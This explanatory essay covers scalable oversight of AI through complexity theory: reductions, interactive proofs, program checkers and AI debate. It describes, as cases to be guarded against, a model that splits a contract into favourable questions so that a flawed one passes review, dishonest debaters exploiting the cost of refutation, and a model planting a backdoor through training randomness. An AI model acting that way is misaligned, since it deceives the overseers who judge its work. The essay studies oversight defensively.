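# When scalable oversight is a genuine reduction: complexity theory and the judging of powerful AI systems

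## Reductions, oracles and interactive proofs

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that deals with judging AI outputs too complex or too numerous for people to judge unaided. The usual example is a developer who wants to train a language model to draft long legal contracts. Someone has to label each draft as good or bad, and the developer adjusts the model towards the good ones. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), who introduced the example in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, observe that every passage has to be right, since misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, but that no developer can pay experts to read a whole contract closely for one training label. Large code changes raise the same difficulty, with engineers as the experts.

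Reading a random sample of a contract is little help in finding a single error. If one of 2,000 clauses is wrong, an expert who reads 50 at random has a 2.5 per cent chance of coming across it. A scalable oversight scheme is meant to do better by replacing the question of whether the contract is sound with a few smaller questions that an expert can answer. These are chosen so that the answers settle the original question even though the expert leaves most of the contract unread. In the scheme of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, two AI models argue over the contract and a human rater sees only a few sentences. Under the assumptions of their theorems, that number stays the same however long the contract is.

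Geoffrey Irving, one of the three and later at the UK AI Security Institute, has described the promise in general terms. There is a checking procedure that uses human judgement at many steps, and its verdict would be safe to rely on if someone ran it in full. Doing so would take too many resources, so a protocol has to reach the same verdict while skipping most of the steps. Whether a given protocol does this is partly a mathematical question, and complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory and other resources solving problems takes, has the tools for it. The central tool is the reduction, a way to solve one problem using answers to another, with fewer resources than solving the first directly would take.

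### Translating one problem into another

Complexity theorists define a problem as the set of all strings of symbols for which the right answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. Each string the question can be asked about is an instance, for example the full text of a contract. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes an oversight task that already has this form: a language model reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and outputs one bit for each law, yes if the company broke it and no if it did not. The restriction to yes or no is less limiting than it seems, because a question with a long answer can usually be broken into yes-or-no questions about the answer's successive symbols.

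A many-one reduction from problem A to problem B is a procedure f that turns every instance x of A into a single instance f(x) of B, such that f(x) has the answer yes exactly when x does. For example, let A be the problem of deciding whether a map of towns and roads has a round trip that keeps to the roads and visits each town once. Let B be the yes-or-no form of the travelling salesman problem, which is to decide, given the distance between every two towns and a budget, whether there is a round trip through all the towns whose length stays within the budget. To translate A into B, set the distance between two towns to 1 if a road joins them and 2 otherwise, and set the budget to the number of towns.

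With five towns the budget is 5. A round trip has five legs, so it stays within the budget only if every leg has length 1, meaning every leg is a road. If the map shows five roads in a ring, the shortest trip has length 5 and the answer to both questions is yes. Without one of those roads, the shortest trip has length 6 and both answers are no. Anyone who can solve B can now solve A, and the translation only required filling in ten distances. The word "exactly" in the definition matters for oversight because a translation that preserved every yes but turned some noes into yeses would let bad contracts through.

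A Turing reduction is less restrictive because it allows several questions about B, lets later questions depend on earlier answers, and permits any rule for combining the answers. For example, Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* reports that in March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units on a mathematical map. Two budget questions settle whether that is the shortest possible length. The first is whether there is a trip within 855,597 units, and the second is whether there is one within 855,596. Helsgaun's length is the shortest if the first answer is yes and the second is no.

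If nobody has guessed the shortest length, finding it takes a few more questions. By June 2003 researchers had shown that no trip could be shorter than 855,528 units, which left 70 possible values. A budget question at the middle of the remaining range cuts it in half, so seven questions are enough, though each may still be very hard to answer. The reduction shows only that someone who could answer budget questions could find the shortest length with little further effort.

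### Six classes of problem

Theorists group problems into classes by the resources needed to solve them, and they usually draw the line at polynomial growth. Resource use is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Theorists treat "polynomial" as a rough equivalent of "practical". The theory of oversight uses six classes.

| Class | Problems in the class | Picture |
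|---|---|---|
| P | A program can decide them in polynomial time | Does the contract define every term that it uses in capitals? |
| NP | A yes answer has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time | Is there a round trip within the budget? The trip is the proof |
| coNP | A no answer has such a proof | Does every round trip exceed the budget? One cheap trip proves the answer no |
| MA | As NP, except that the checker may toss coins and may err with probability below 1/3 | An inspector tests a written proof at random points |
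| PSPACE | A program can decide them with polynomial memory, however long it takes | Can the first player force a win in a board game of limited length? |
| NEXP | A yes answer has a proof, but the proof may be exponentially long | A ledger with more lines than anyone could ever read |

(MA stands for Merlin and Arthur: a wizard of unlimited power writes the proof and a king with ordinary powers and a coin checks it.)

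The Swedish trip shows how much harder it can be in practice to confirm a coNP claim than an NP claim. Anyone with the distances could confirm the length of Helsgaun's route by adding them up. Proving that no shorter route existed took another fourteen months and, according to Eurasia Review, the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on a single computer. Contracts and code have the same asymmetry. A critic can show that a contract has a loophole by pointing to it, but a drafter has nothing comparable to point to when claiming that it has none.

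Some relations between the classes are easy to prove. P lies inside both NP and coNP, NP lies inside MA, and PSPACE contains all four and lies inside NEXP. Proved separations are rare. NP is strictly smaller than NEXP, and it follows that P and coNP are too, but no one has proved even that P differs from PSPACE. Most researchers believe, without proof, that P differs from NP, that NP differs from coNP, and that PSPACE is larger than all three. Most also think that MA equals NP, which would mean that the checker's coins add no power.

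In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic cast some doubt on these beliefs when each announced that an AI model had refuted the exponential-time hypothesis. Much of the field had worked on the assumption that this hypothesis was true. It holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard NP problem, needs time 2ᶜⁿ for some fixed c above zero. 3-SAT asks whether n switches can be set to meet every condition on a list, where each condition names three switches and requires at least one of them to be in the position stated for it. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow wrote that he had not checked the proof himself but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, and Ryan Williams, who had long doubted it, are helping to organise an independent review, according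 to the interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*.

The refutation doesn't settle whether P equals NP. The exponent in the new running time grows like n log log n / √(log n), only a little more slowly than n, and a polynomial algorithm would need a vastly smaller exponent. A month later, a proof checked by the verification software Lean showed that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P and NP question. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow called it the most important complexity result of the year so far, but added that it provides no technique for separating the traditional classes. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was more shaken. OpenAI had just claimed a proof that the number of operations needed to multiply matrices has a lower limit well above the one many experts expected, and he had never thought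 a result of that kind would be much easier to reach than P ≠ NP.

Expert opinion about which questions are out of reach is therefore a weaker guide than it was a year earlier. This matters for the assumptions behind an oversight guarantee. Guan and colleagues cite the recent results as a reason to be cautious about proof systems that depend on unproved cryptographic assumptions, and they designed their own protocol so that it needs no such assumptions.

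### Human judgement as an oracle

The table doesn't include people, although human judgement decides whether a contract is good. Theorists model that judgement as an oracle, a black box that can be queried but not inspected. Formally, an oracle O is a function that takes a string of fixed length and returns 0 or 1. A machine M with access to O, written Mᴼ, can query O at any point and get the answer in a single step. In a Turing reduction, the solver for problem B acts as an oracle, since the reduction uses its answers but not the method that produced them.

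Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a model in which the machine M stands for a set of rules and instructions in ordinary language, and the oracle stands for human judgement and any other outside feedback, such as search results or sensor readings. They also consider a random oracle, where each answer is an independent draw with a fixed probability of yes, because people may answer the same question differently on different days.

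Every class in the table has a version with an oracle. NPᴼ contains the problems whose yes answers have a proof that a machine can check in polynomial time with the help of O. For a contract, the proof might be a long written argument that goes clause by clause and that people could confirm through many small judgements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider NPᴼ and MAᴼ arguably the most important classes for safety, because they cover the case where an AI proposes a plan and then argues at length that it will work. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three authors, uses a version with an explicit time limit. NTIMEᴼ(T) is defined like NPᴼ, except that the machine must be able to check the proof in T steps. coNTIMEᴼ(T) contains the problems whose no answers have such a proof.

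A rater who can make only a few judgements can't use an argument of that length. Membership in NPᴼ guarantees that a check exists, but the check may take as much human time as reading the contract, and reducing that time requires interaction.

### Provers and verifiers

An interactive proof is a conversation between a powerful, untrusted prover and a weak, honest verifier who can toss coins. The prover tries to get the verifier to accept a statement. In oversight, the prover is the AI model and the verifier is the judge, the limited human or trusted checker whose verdict decides the reward. A protocol must be complete and sound. Completeness means that an honest prover can get a true statement accepted. Soundness means that no prover, whatever its strategy, can get a false statement accepted except with a small probability, called the soundness error.

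A textbook protocol shows how a verifier can check something that it could not work out alone. Take two road maps on which the towns have numbers instead of names. The prover claims that they show different networks, and that no renumbering of the towns would turn one map into the other. Had the claim been that the networks are the same, the prover could simply write down the renumbering. To show that they differ by that route it would have to rule out every renumbering, and 20 towns allow about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them. The protocol gets by with a coin:

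1. The verifier tosses a coin in secret and picks the first or the second map accordingly.
2. The verifier renumbers the towns on that map at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which of the two maps it came from.
4. The verifier accepts if the prover is right.

If the networks differ, a powerful prover can compare the scrambled map with both originals and will always be right, so completeness is perfect. If they are the same, the scrambled map looks the same whichever way the coin fell. The prover can only guess and is right half the time, so the soundness error of one round is 1/2.

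The verifier repeats the round with a new coin toss and a new scrambling each time, and rejects at the first wrong answer. A false claim survives t rounds with probability 2⁻ᵗ, which is 1 in 1,024 after 10 rounds, less than one in a million after 20, and about one in 1.1 trillion after 40. Guan and colleagues chose 2⁻⁴⁰ as the soundness error in their experiments, though they reach it in a single run of a different protocol. In each round the verifier only tosses a coin and does some renumbering, while the prover does all the hard comparing. The protocol depends on the prover not seeing the coin.

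Repetition works more slowly when an honest prover can also fail. The definition of MA requires only that the verifier accept a good proof of a true statement with probability above 2/3 and any proof of a false one with probability below 1/3. Rejecting at the first failure would therefore throw out some true statements, so the verifier takes the majority verdict over several runs. If each run errs with probability 1/3, the majority of three runs errs about 26 per cent of the time and the majority of eleven about 12 per cent. The error falls exponentially with more runs, but slowly at first. With perfect completeness, where one failure is enough to reject, eleven runs would reduce an error of 1/3 to 1 in 177,147. In either case repetition reduces only random errors, so it doesn't help when a human oracle misjudges a clause the same way every time.

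With enough rounds, a verifier questioning a single prover can decide every problem in PSPACE, although this theorem does not hold in general when the computation can consult an arbitrary oracle. Debate adds a second prover who argues the opposite side. In the definition that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use, completeness and soundness both require the honest debater, who argues for the true answer, to win with high probability against any opponent. Completeness covers the case where the true answer is yes, and soundness the case where it is no.

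### Who does the translating

In the example of the towns and roads, the translation was a fixed procedure of a few lines. Anyone can read it, and a short argument proves it correct for every map. Whoever runs it has no stake in the answer. Textbook reductions all share these features, so we can trust the translation even if we don't know how the solver for problem B works.

In an interactive proof, the verifier does not trust the prover's answers, but it knows which computation is at issue without having to ask the prover. In the single-prover protocols of *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), the verifier starts with a compact description of the computation, and the prover must show that the computation outputs 1 on the given input. In those of Guan and colleagues, the verifier reads the full description once in advance and stores a representation of it.

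For a contract, there is usually no such description of how to get from a draft to a verdict through small human judgements. Writing one would mean working out which clauses interact and which set of questions is enough to reach the verdict. In practice an AI model has to do much of that work, and the system under review often writes the argument that the judge uses to review it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues name as both a key requirement and a limitation of their results that the models must be able to produce reasoning that people could have judged correct with extensive and careful analysis.

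Suppose, then, that a model earns its reward when a contract passes, and that it breaks "is this contract sound?" into forty questions about matters such as payment, delivery and confidentiality. The contract is flawed because of how its termination clause interacts with the cap on liability, which none of the questions covers. The expert answers all forty correctly, every answer is favourable, and the contract passes. The model's translation has turned a no into a yes, which the definition of a many-one reduction forbids and a trusted translator would never have done. Suppose instead that the list is complete, but its last question asks whether any combination of clauses is open to abuse. The translation is now faithful, but the expert has to read the whole contract to answer that question.

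An oversight scheme therefore needs a way to make a bad translation lose. It can let an opponent name the missing question, or it can give the verifier tests that a misleading breakdown is likely to fail. Each remedy takes human judgement and computing time, and the scheme is a reduction only if the total is less than reading the contract would take.

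## How cheap the transformation must be

A translation can be correct and still save no work. Let A be the problem of deciding whether a contract defines every capitalised term it uses, and let B be the problem of deciding whether a number is even. Both are in P. Suppose a translator reads the contract, looks up every capitalised term, and outputs 2 if it finds all the definitions and 3 if it doesn't. The output is even exactly when the contract passes, so this is a correct many-one reduction, and it runs in polynomial time. But the translator has to solve A to produce its output, so solving B afterwards adds nothing useful.

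The trick works for every problem A in P and every problem B that has at least one yes instance and one no instance. The translator solves A's instance itself, then outputs a fixed yes or no instance of B depending on the answer. Allowing this would defeat one of the main uses of reductions, which is to identify the hardest problems in a class. These are called complete problems, meaning that they belong to the class and every problem in the class reduces to them. If polynomial-time reductions were allowed within P, deciding whether a number is even would be complete for P, and so would every other problem in P except the two whose answer never varies.

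Theorists therefore define completeness for P with a weaker translator, the logarithmic-space reduction. It can reread its input any number of times, but its working memory grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, which leaves room for a few pointers into the text and a few counters. In a contract of a million characters, a pointer takes 20 bits, so five pointers take 100 bits.

Such a translator can still turn a program's run into a network of logic gates. Working out what a given network outputs on given inputs is a complete problem for P. The translator writes a block of gates for each memory cell at each step of the run. All the blocks follow the same small pattern, so it only has to keep track of which cell and which step it has reached. It writes down the whole computation without carrying it out, and leaves the evaluation to the solver.

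The transformation must therefore be weaker than the class of problems it is applied to. That it is weaker is often only a conjecture. For example, no one has proved that logarithmic memory is too little to decide every problem in P. Similarly, polynomial-time reductions between NP problems are informative only if P differs from NP, since otherwise the translator in the example of the towns and roads could have found the round trip itself.

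An oversight scheme can break the requirement without anyone noticing. Suppose an expert writes the forty questions about a contract and hands them to less expensive raters. To know that forty are enough, the expert has to work out how the clauses interact, which requires reading the whole contract. The scheme then needs the raters' answers in addition to the expert reading they were meant to replace.

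Handing the translation to an AI model saves the expert's time, but somebody then has to check it. Certifying a translator once and for all is harder than it may sound. *A Note on the Hardness of Verifying and Generating Reductions* (2026) examines whether a proposed procedure correctly reduces one problem to another on all inputs of n bits within a time limit. Because the claim covers every input, checking it adds a further "for all" to the complexity of the two problems. If both problems are in P, checking the reduction is in coNP. A single mistranslated input refutes the claim, but confirming it means establishing that all 2ⁿ inputs are translated correctly, about 1.3 × 10³⁰ of them when n is 100.

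### Program checking

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan faced the same difficulty with ordinary software in the mid-1980s. Proving a program correct on all inputs takes a lot of work, so they proposed checking each output as the program produces it. Mori and Itoh, in *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers*, describe the idea as an application of interactive proofs in which the program acts as the prover.

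A checker for a function f receives an input x and a program P that may or may not compute f. It can run P on x and on any other inputs it chooses. If P is correct on every input, the checker must accept with high probability. If P gives a wrong answer on x, the checker must reject with high probability. Either verdict is acceptable if P is right on x but wrong on some other input. A program is easier to check than an AI model in one respect, because the definition treats P as a fixed function whose answers cannot depend on the checker's earlier questions.

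So far the definition would admit a checker that computes f(x) itself and compares the result with P's output. Blum and Kannan ruled this out by requiring the checker to run asymptotically faster than any program that computes f, with each call to P counted as one step. Like the memory limit on reductions within the class P, this condition is meant to prevent the transformation from solving the problem itself. It also makes the check more independent, since a checker without the time to compute f has to use another method and is less likely to repeat the program's mistakes.

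"Any program" is a demanding standard because it requires a proof that no fast program exists. According to *A (De)constructive Approach to Program Checking* (Gutfreund, Healy and colleagues, 2007), most work in the field concentrated on checkers that meet a weaker standard, which is to beat the best program known for the function.

The standard example, which predates the definition, comes from the 1970s, when the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to test whether a matrix C is the product of two n × n matrices A and B. The checker tosses n coins to get a column r of zeros and ones. It then multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares that with C times r, which avoids multiplying A by B.

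Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose that a program returns (19, 22) and (43, 51), with one wrong entry. Two coins can fall in four ways:

| Coin tosses r | A(Br) | Cr | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Accept |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Accept |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Reject |
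| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Reject |

The check catches a wrong product at least half the time, whatever the size of the matrices and wherever the errors are. Suppose C is wrong in column j of some row, and fix all the coins except coin j. Changing coin j from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two sides in that row by the size of the error, so the difference can't be zero for both values, and the check catches the mistake for at least one of them. A correct product always passes, so k rounds with fresh coins reduce the probability of a wrong verdict to at most 2⁻ᵏ, as in the road-map protocol.

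Each round of the check takes about 3n² multiplications, while the schoolbook method of multiplying the matrices takes n³. For n = 1,000, that is 3 million against a billion. Twenty rounds take 60 million multiplications, 6 per cent of the number needed to compute the product, and let a wrong answer through less than once in a million times. For n = 10, however, twenty rounds take 6,000 multiplications and the product itself takes only 1,000. Twenty rounds take less work than the product only when n is above 60. An asymptotic speedup is guaranteed only for large problems, so a protocol with the same kind of guarantee may take more work than it saves on a two-page contract.

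Freivalds' check is easily faster than the best known program, which needs roughly n^2.37 operations. It was long unclear whether the check is also faster than every possible program, because many experts expected someone to eventually find a method that needs close to n² operations. The lower bound that OpenAI claimed in 2026 would rule out such a method. If the proof holds, Freivalds' check fully meets Blum and Kannan's condition.

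Some checkers have even less time. *Spot-Checkers* (Ergün, Kannan and colleagues, 1999) requires the checker to run in much less time than it would take to read the data once. The checker only has to provide evidence that the output is reasonably correct. That standard is sensible for a long list that is supposed to be in order, but poor for a contract, where one bad clause can be ruinous. A judge who reads only a few sentences of a contract needs someone else to point to the right ones.

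### Four budgets

Blum and Kannan's condition limits the checker's time. An oversight scheme has four budgets to keep within:

1. the judge's time
2. the number of human judgements
3. the honest AI's computation
4. the honest AI's computation relative to a dishonest one's

Freivalds' check satisfies all of these constraints. The judge does about n² work per round and needs no human input. An honest AI does only the multiplication it had to do anyway. A dishonest AI gains nothing from extra computing power as long as it commits to C before the judge draws its random vectors.

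With contracts, it is harder to keep both human time and the number of human judgements low. Suppose that a contract has 2,000 clauses and that an expert needs three minutes for each, or 100 hours in all. Asking the expert whether the whole contract is sound takes one judgement, the minimum for the second budget, but uses all 100 hours. Now suppose that an AI model writes out an argument in 50,000 small steps, and that a person can judge each step in five seconds. Checking them all takes 69 hours, which saves some time but raises the number of judgements from one to 50,000. More judgements also create more chances for error. If people misjudge one step in 10,000 and their errors are independent, the chance that all 50,000 judgements are right is below 1 per cent.

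A protocol can meet the first two budgets when the third can't realistically be met. The protocol for telling two road maps apart takes the verifier little computation, but a prover that tried every renumbering would have an enormous number to check for 20 towns, and 21 times as many for 21. Training can't teach a model to give an honest answer it can't compute.

The fourth budget matters because a developer will usually train the honest and dishonest sides with similar resources, and often they are copies of one model. Suppose a report contains a hundred statements, one of them false, and an opponent wins by naming the false one. The judge has to confirm only one error, and the opponent can easily check all hundred statements. But the author knew from the start which statement was false, while the opponent has to check about fifty on average to find it. With equal computing power and a deadline,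 the dishonest side can win most of the time. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, cites an informal version of this problem, Brandolini's law, which holds that refuting nonsense takes ten times the energy of producing it.

The gap can be far larger than tenfold. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) points out that multiplying two 1,000-digit primes takes a split second, while recovering them from the product is practically impossible. The honest side in a dispute could not, in practice, refute a false claim that this product is prime if the rules required it to name a factor.

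### Evaluation and generation

Any scheme that stays within these limits depends on work being easier to judge than to do. Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, defended this as a general principle in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). His plan was for AI systems to do alignment research and for people to evaluate the results with help from AI assistants. He argued that evaluation is easier than generation in many domains. For example, spectators who could never play football professionally can follow who is winning a match, and buyers can compare smartphones they couldn't build.

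His most detailed example is NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours by his estimate, while four three-hour reviews take 12. Yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77 per cent of the time, and on accepting the most highly rated papers 94 per cent of the time. These figures support him less strongly than they may seem to, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5 per cent of them. Agreement also measures only consistency, so reviewers who all overlook the same flaw can still agree.

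Leike's case is stronger where an assistant does the searching. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) gives the example of a large code base with subtle bugs. A person may never find a bug unaided, but can confirm it once a model identifies the line and an input that makes the program fail. In an experiment he cites, people who read model-written critiques found 50 per cent more flaws in summaries than people without them. The summaries were not hard for people to judge, however, so the result is weak evidence about tasks that are too hard for them.

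He also appeals to the widespread belief that P differs from NP. This isn't enough to establish the general principle, because NP contains only problems whose yes answers can be checked quickly. If P ≠ NP, finding an answer is harder than checking one for some of these problems, but we still don't know how many of the questions that matter in oversight are like this. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove a related result, that finding sound assertions about programs is harder than checking given ones. They also prove a version of Rice's theorem, a classical result on the limits of deciding how programs behave, for both tasks, so checking can be easier than finding and still have no general method.

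In some clear cases, producing something is easier than checking it. Leike himself mentions that it is easier to write one's own signature than to tell whether a signature is genuine, and easier to encrypt a picture of a dog than to recognise that encrypted data contains one. Wei gives an example from science: anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. It is also trivial to write a program that halts, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it halts.

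An overseer can partly handle such cases by rejecting any work that comes without a checkable justification. Leike applies this approach to a model that writes code relying on its hunch that some number is prime. An assistant points out that there is no evidence for the hunch, and the developers discard the code whether or not the hunch was right. In the terms of interactive proofs, they keep soundness and give up some completeness. They lose correct work that the model couldn't justify, and have to use slower code or do the task themselves.

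This answer depends on the overseer noticing that something is missing, and Leike concedes that an adversary can make that difficult. A model that controls the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor in another model, and a reviewer who doesn't know the technique will miss it in the training code. If the reviewer also can't safely run a piece of code, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding a hidden flaw, which would make evaluation harder than generation.

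Claims that no better option exists, such as the one about the Swedish round trip, are a particularly hard case, but some problems of this type do have short proofs. Suppose that a bakery earns €3 on a loaf and €2 on a tray of rolls. It can bake at most four items, of which at most three can be loaves, and a program outputs a plan of three loaves and one tray, which earns €11. Doubling the first limit and adding the second shows that no plan earns more. Twice the number of items plus the number of loaves is at most 8 + 3 = 11, and this sum counts each loaf three times and each tray twice, so it equals the earnings in euros. Cook notes that such certificates always exist for linear programming problems like this one, so a phone can confirm a solution that a powerful computer found.

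The bakery's certificate works because someone has written down what counts as better. In a discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, an essay on the researcher Paul Christiano's more optimistic view of verification, its author gave the example of choosing the best refrigerator according to one's own long-term values. The author couldn't write a test for that, and couldn't check a purported proof either, because recognising a false premise about one's values requires knowing them. Similarly, formal tools can verify that code meets a specification, but writing the specification may take as much work as writing the code.

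One commenter replied that the refrigerator question isn't a problem in the sense of complexity theory, since nobody has defined its yes instances. That seems right, and it shows that the objection covers two cases. A protocol may help if the criterion is clear and the difficulty is the number of alternatives, but if nobody can state the criterion, a protocol can only pass the question on to human judgement.

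The main disagreement is over how much of this stands in the way of delegating safety work to AI. In the discussion on another copy of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the author claims only that one hard-to-verify property is enough to block delegation, if survival depends on that property. A critic objects that Christiano claimed verification is easier than generation, not that it is easy. Both can be true. The author's point matters more for an oversight scheme because a budget is an absolute amount, so a check that takes a tenth of the effort of a task will still exceed the budget if the task is large enough.

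Experience since then has been mixed. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike, by then at Anthropic, reports little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", which lack a clear criterion of success, although much of his team's oversight research in 2025 focused on them. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which the team had labels don't benefit from reasoning, so its techniques had little to add. He remains optimistic because he thinks researchers can measure progress directly in many areas of alignment. *Can we safely automate alignment research* expresses more concern about conceptual work, where the main test of a result is often to have people think about it, which is a weak test.

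### The cost and quality of a label

Much of this dispute treats oversight as either possible or impossible. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that the more central case is one where people could understand any single action if they investigated it for long enough, but there are too many actions to investigate each one that thoroughly. A scheme is then valuable if it gives better labels for the same money, or equally good ones for less. The deciding quantity is the oversight budget per action, which will be a small fraction of the project's total budget.

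Suppose a developer can pay for 20,000 hours of expert time, and reading a contract in full takes 100 hours. If training needs 10,000 labels, experts can spend two hours on each, enough to read 40 of a contract's 2,000 clauses. If 200 labels are enough, the experts can read every contract in full and the developer needs no protocol. The essay therefore treats the number of labels that very powerful models will need as an important open question. If larger models learn from fewer examples, the best strategy may be to buy a few very expensive labels.

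The argument is most persuasive for models only somewhat more capable than people, which its author considers the source of much of the risk. An investigation that used the whole project's budget would be unlikely to miss a dangerous action by such a model, but the review that the project can afford for each action quite plausibly would. One of the three researchers behind doubly-efficient debate commented that their paper deals with the purest quantitative case of this kind. The distinction disappears when an action is so subtle that detecting it would cost more than the entire project, because such an investigation is out of reach in practice.

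Delay also matters, because a scheme may produce enough labels but deliver them too late, leaving AI agents idle while they wait for approval or a model in training to learn from verdicts on its outdated behaviour. The effort needed to produce a good label also changes over time. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, concludes that no fixed reward function stays effective as the model in training becomes more capable. A two-hour review that catches nearly every flaw in one model's contracts may miss many in its successor's.

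## Debate between debaters with unlimited computation

An assistant that points out flaws, as in Leike's plan, makes an AI model's work easier to judge. But its criticism may also be wrong in a way that the judge can't see, and then the judge needs someone to criticise the critic. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, followed this chain to its end. They proposed a contest in which two AI models argue until the remaining disagreement is simple enough for a person to settle. The basic version has five rules:

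1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss.

A developer would train both debaters to win, typically by having one model play against a copy of itself, which is how the program AlphaZero learned Go. The debate is needed only in training, so afterwards a user can take the model's opening answer and skip the argument. Since people don't have time to judge every training debate, Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates.

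The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the claim holds, a debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as empirical, since it may hold for some judges and questions but not others.

In one example, two debaters argue about where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. Neither lists every argument for and against each place. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska.

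This strictness keeps debates short. Suppose a debate has 20 statements, each chosen from ten options. There are then 10²⁰ possible debates, and the right answer may depend on all of them, but the judge reads only one. If both sides play as well as possible, that one debate shows which side has the better case. Similarly, an amateur watching two professionals play Go can count the final score without understanding the moves. For the same reason, a debater needs to refute only one of the opponent's points, whereas competitive debaters lose marks for leaving any point unanswered. Irving and colleagues expect that human judges may find the rule unintuitive and need explicit instructions.

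### Why debate reaches PSPACE

Irving and colleagues support the idea with a theorem in which a polynomial-time program replaces the human judge. The theorem uses quantified formulas, which are statements about variables that are each either true or false. For example, "there is an x such that, for every y, x equals y" is false, because y can always take the value that x doesn't have. The statement "for every y there is an x such that x equals y" is true, because x can take the same value as y.

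Any such formula defines a game. Alice chooses the values of the "there is" variables and Bob those of the "for every" variables, in the order in which the formula lists them. When all the variables have values, the judge checks whether the rest of the formula is true, and Alice wins if it is. Bob wins the first example because he moves after Alice and can always spoil her choice. The order is reversed in the other example, so Alice can always match Bob's choice and win. In general, the formula is true exactly when Alice can win whatever Bob does.

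Deciding whether quantified formulas are true is PSPACE-complete, so a polynomial-time translator can turn any problem in PSPACE into such a game. The judge runs the translator, the debaters play, and optimal play gives the right answer. Debate can't go beyond PSPACE, because a program can work out the winner of any polynomial-length debate by trying the possible statements one after another, storing only the line of play it is currently exploring. This takes polynomial memory, though perhaps exponential time. Therefore, DEBATE = PSPACE.

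The translation relies on repeated halving. Suppose a program with polynomial memory runs for 2³⁰ steps, about a billion, and Alice claims that it ends by accepting. She states what its memory contains halfway through. If her claim about the end is false, she must be wrong about at least one half of the run, and Bob names that half. Alice then states what the memory contains at the midpoint of the disputed half, and the process repeats. After 30 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

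Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers. There are six primes below 16. Suppose that Alice claims there are seven:

| Disputed range | Alice's count | How she splits it | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 up to 7, and 3 from 8 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 up to 11, and 2 from 12 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 up to 13, and 1 from 14 | 14 to 15 |
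| 14 to 15 | 1 | 14 is prime, 15 is not | 14 |

The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up to the count above it, and then tests whether 14 is prime. It isn't, so Alice loses. For all of the roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁹ numbers of up to 64 bits, the debate takes 64 rounds, and the judge still runs only one primality test.

The number of statements in a debate determines the class of problems the judge can decide. With no statements, the judge decides alone and the class is P. If one debater offers one statement for the judge to check, the class is NP. If Alice makes a statement and Bob replies, the class is Σ₂P, which contains the questions of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, the judge accepts?". Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". The resulting classes make up the polynomial hierarchy, and most theorists believe each is larger than the one before. If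 the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class is PSPACE.

Halving has a weakness when the process in dispute involves chance. Suppose Alice has to report a typical result of 100 coin tosses and says they all came up heads. Bob can't fault any single toss, because heads is always plausible, but the chance of 100 heads is about 1 in 10³⁰. The theorem still holds if the question fixes the random numbers in advance. But Irving and colleagues doubt that practical models could learn to play that version, especially for chaotic processes. They leave open whether a more natural protocol exists.

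### The experiment with handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 were too weak to hold a useful debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small neural network that saw only a few pixels of an image. They trained it in advance to recognise digits from randomly chosen nonzero pixels, and it identified the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time with six pixels and 48.2 per cent with four.

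In the debate, both players saw the whole image. One had to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. After stating their digits, they took turns revealing one nonzero pixel at a time, and the judge then decided which digit better fitted the revealed pixels. Neither player could misreport a pixel, but the liar could choose pixels that misled the judge. The players were search algorithms, not trained models. Before each move, they simulated 10,000 continuations and used the judge network to evaluate the outcomes.

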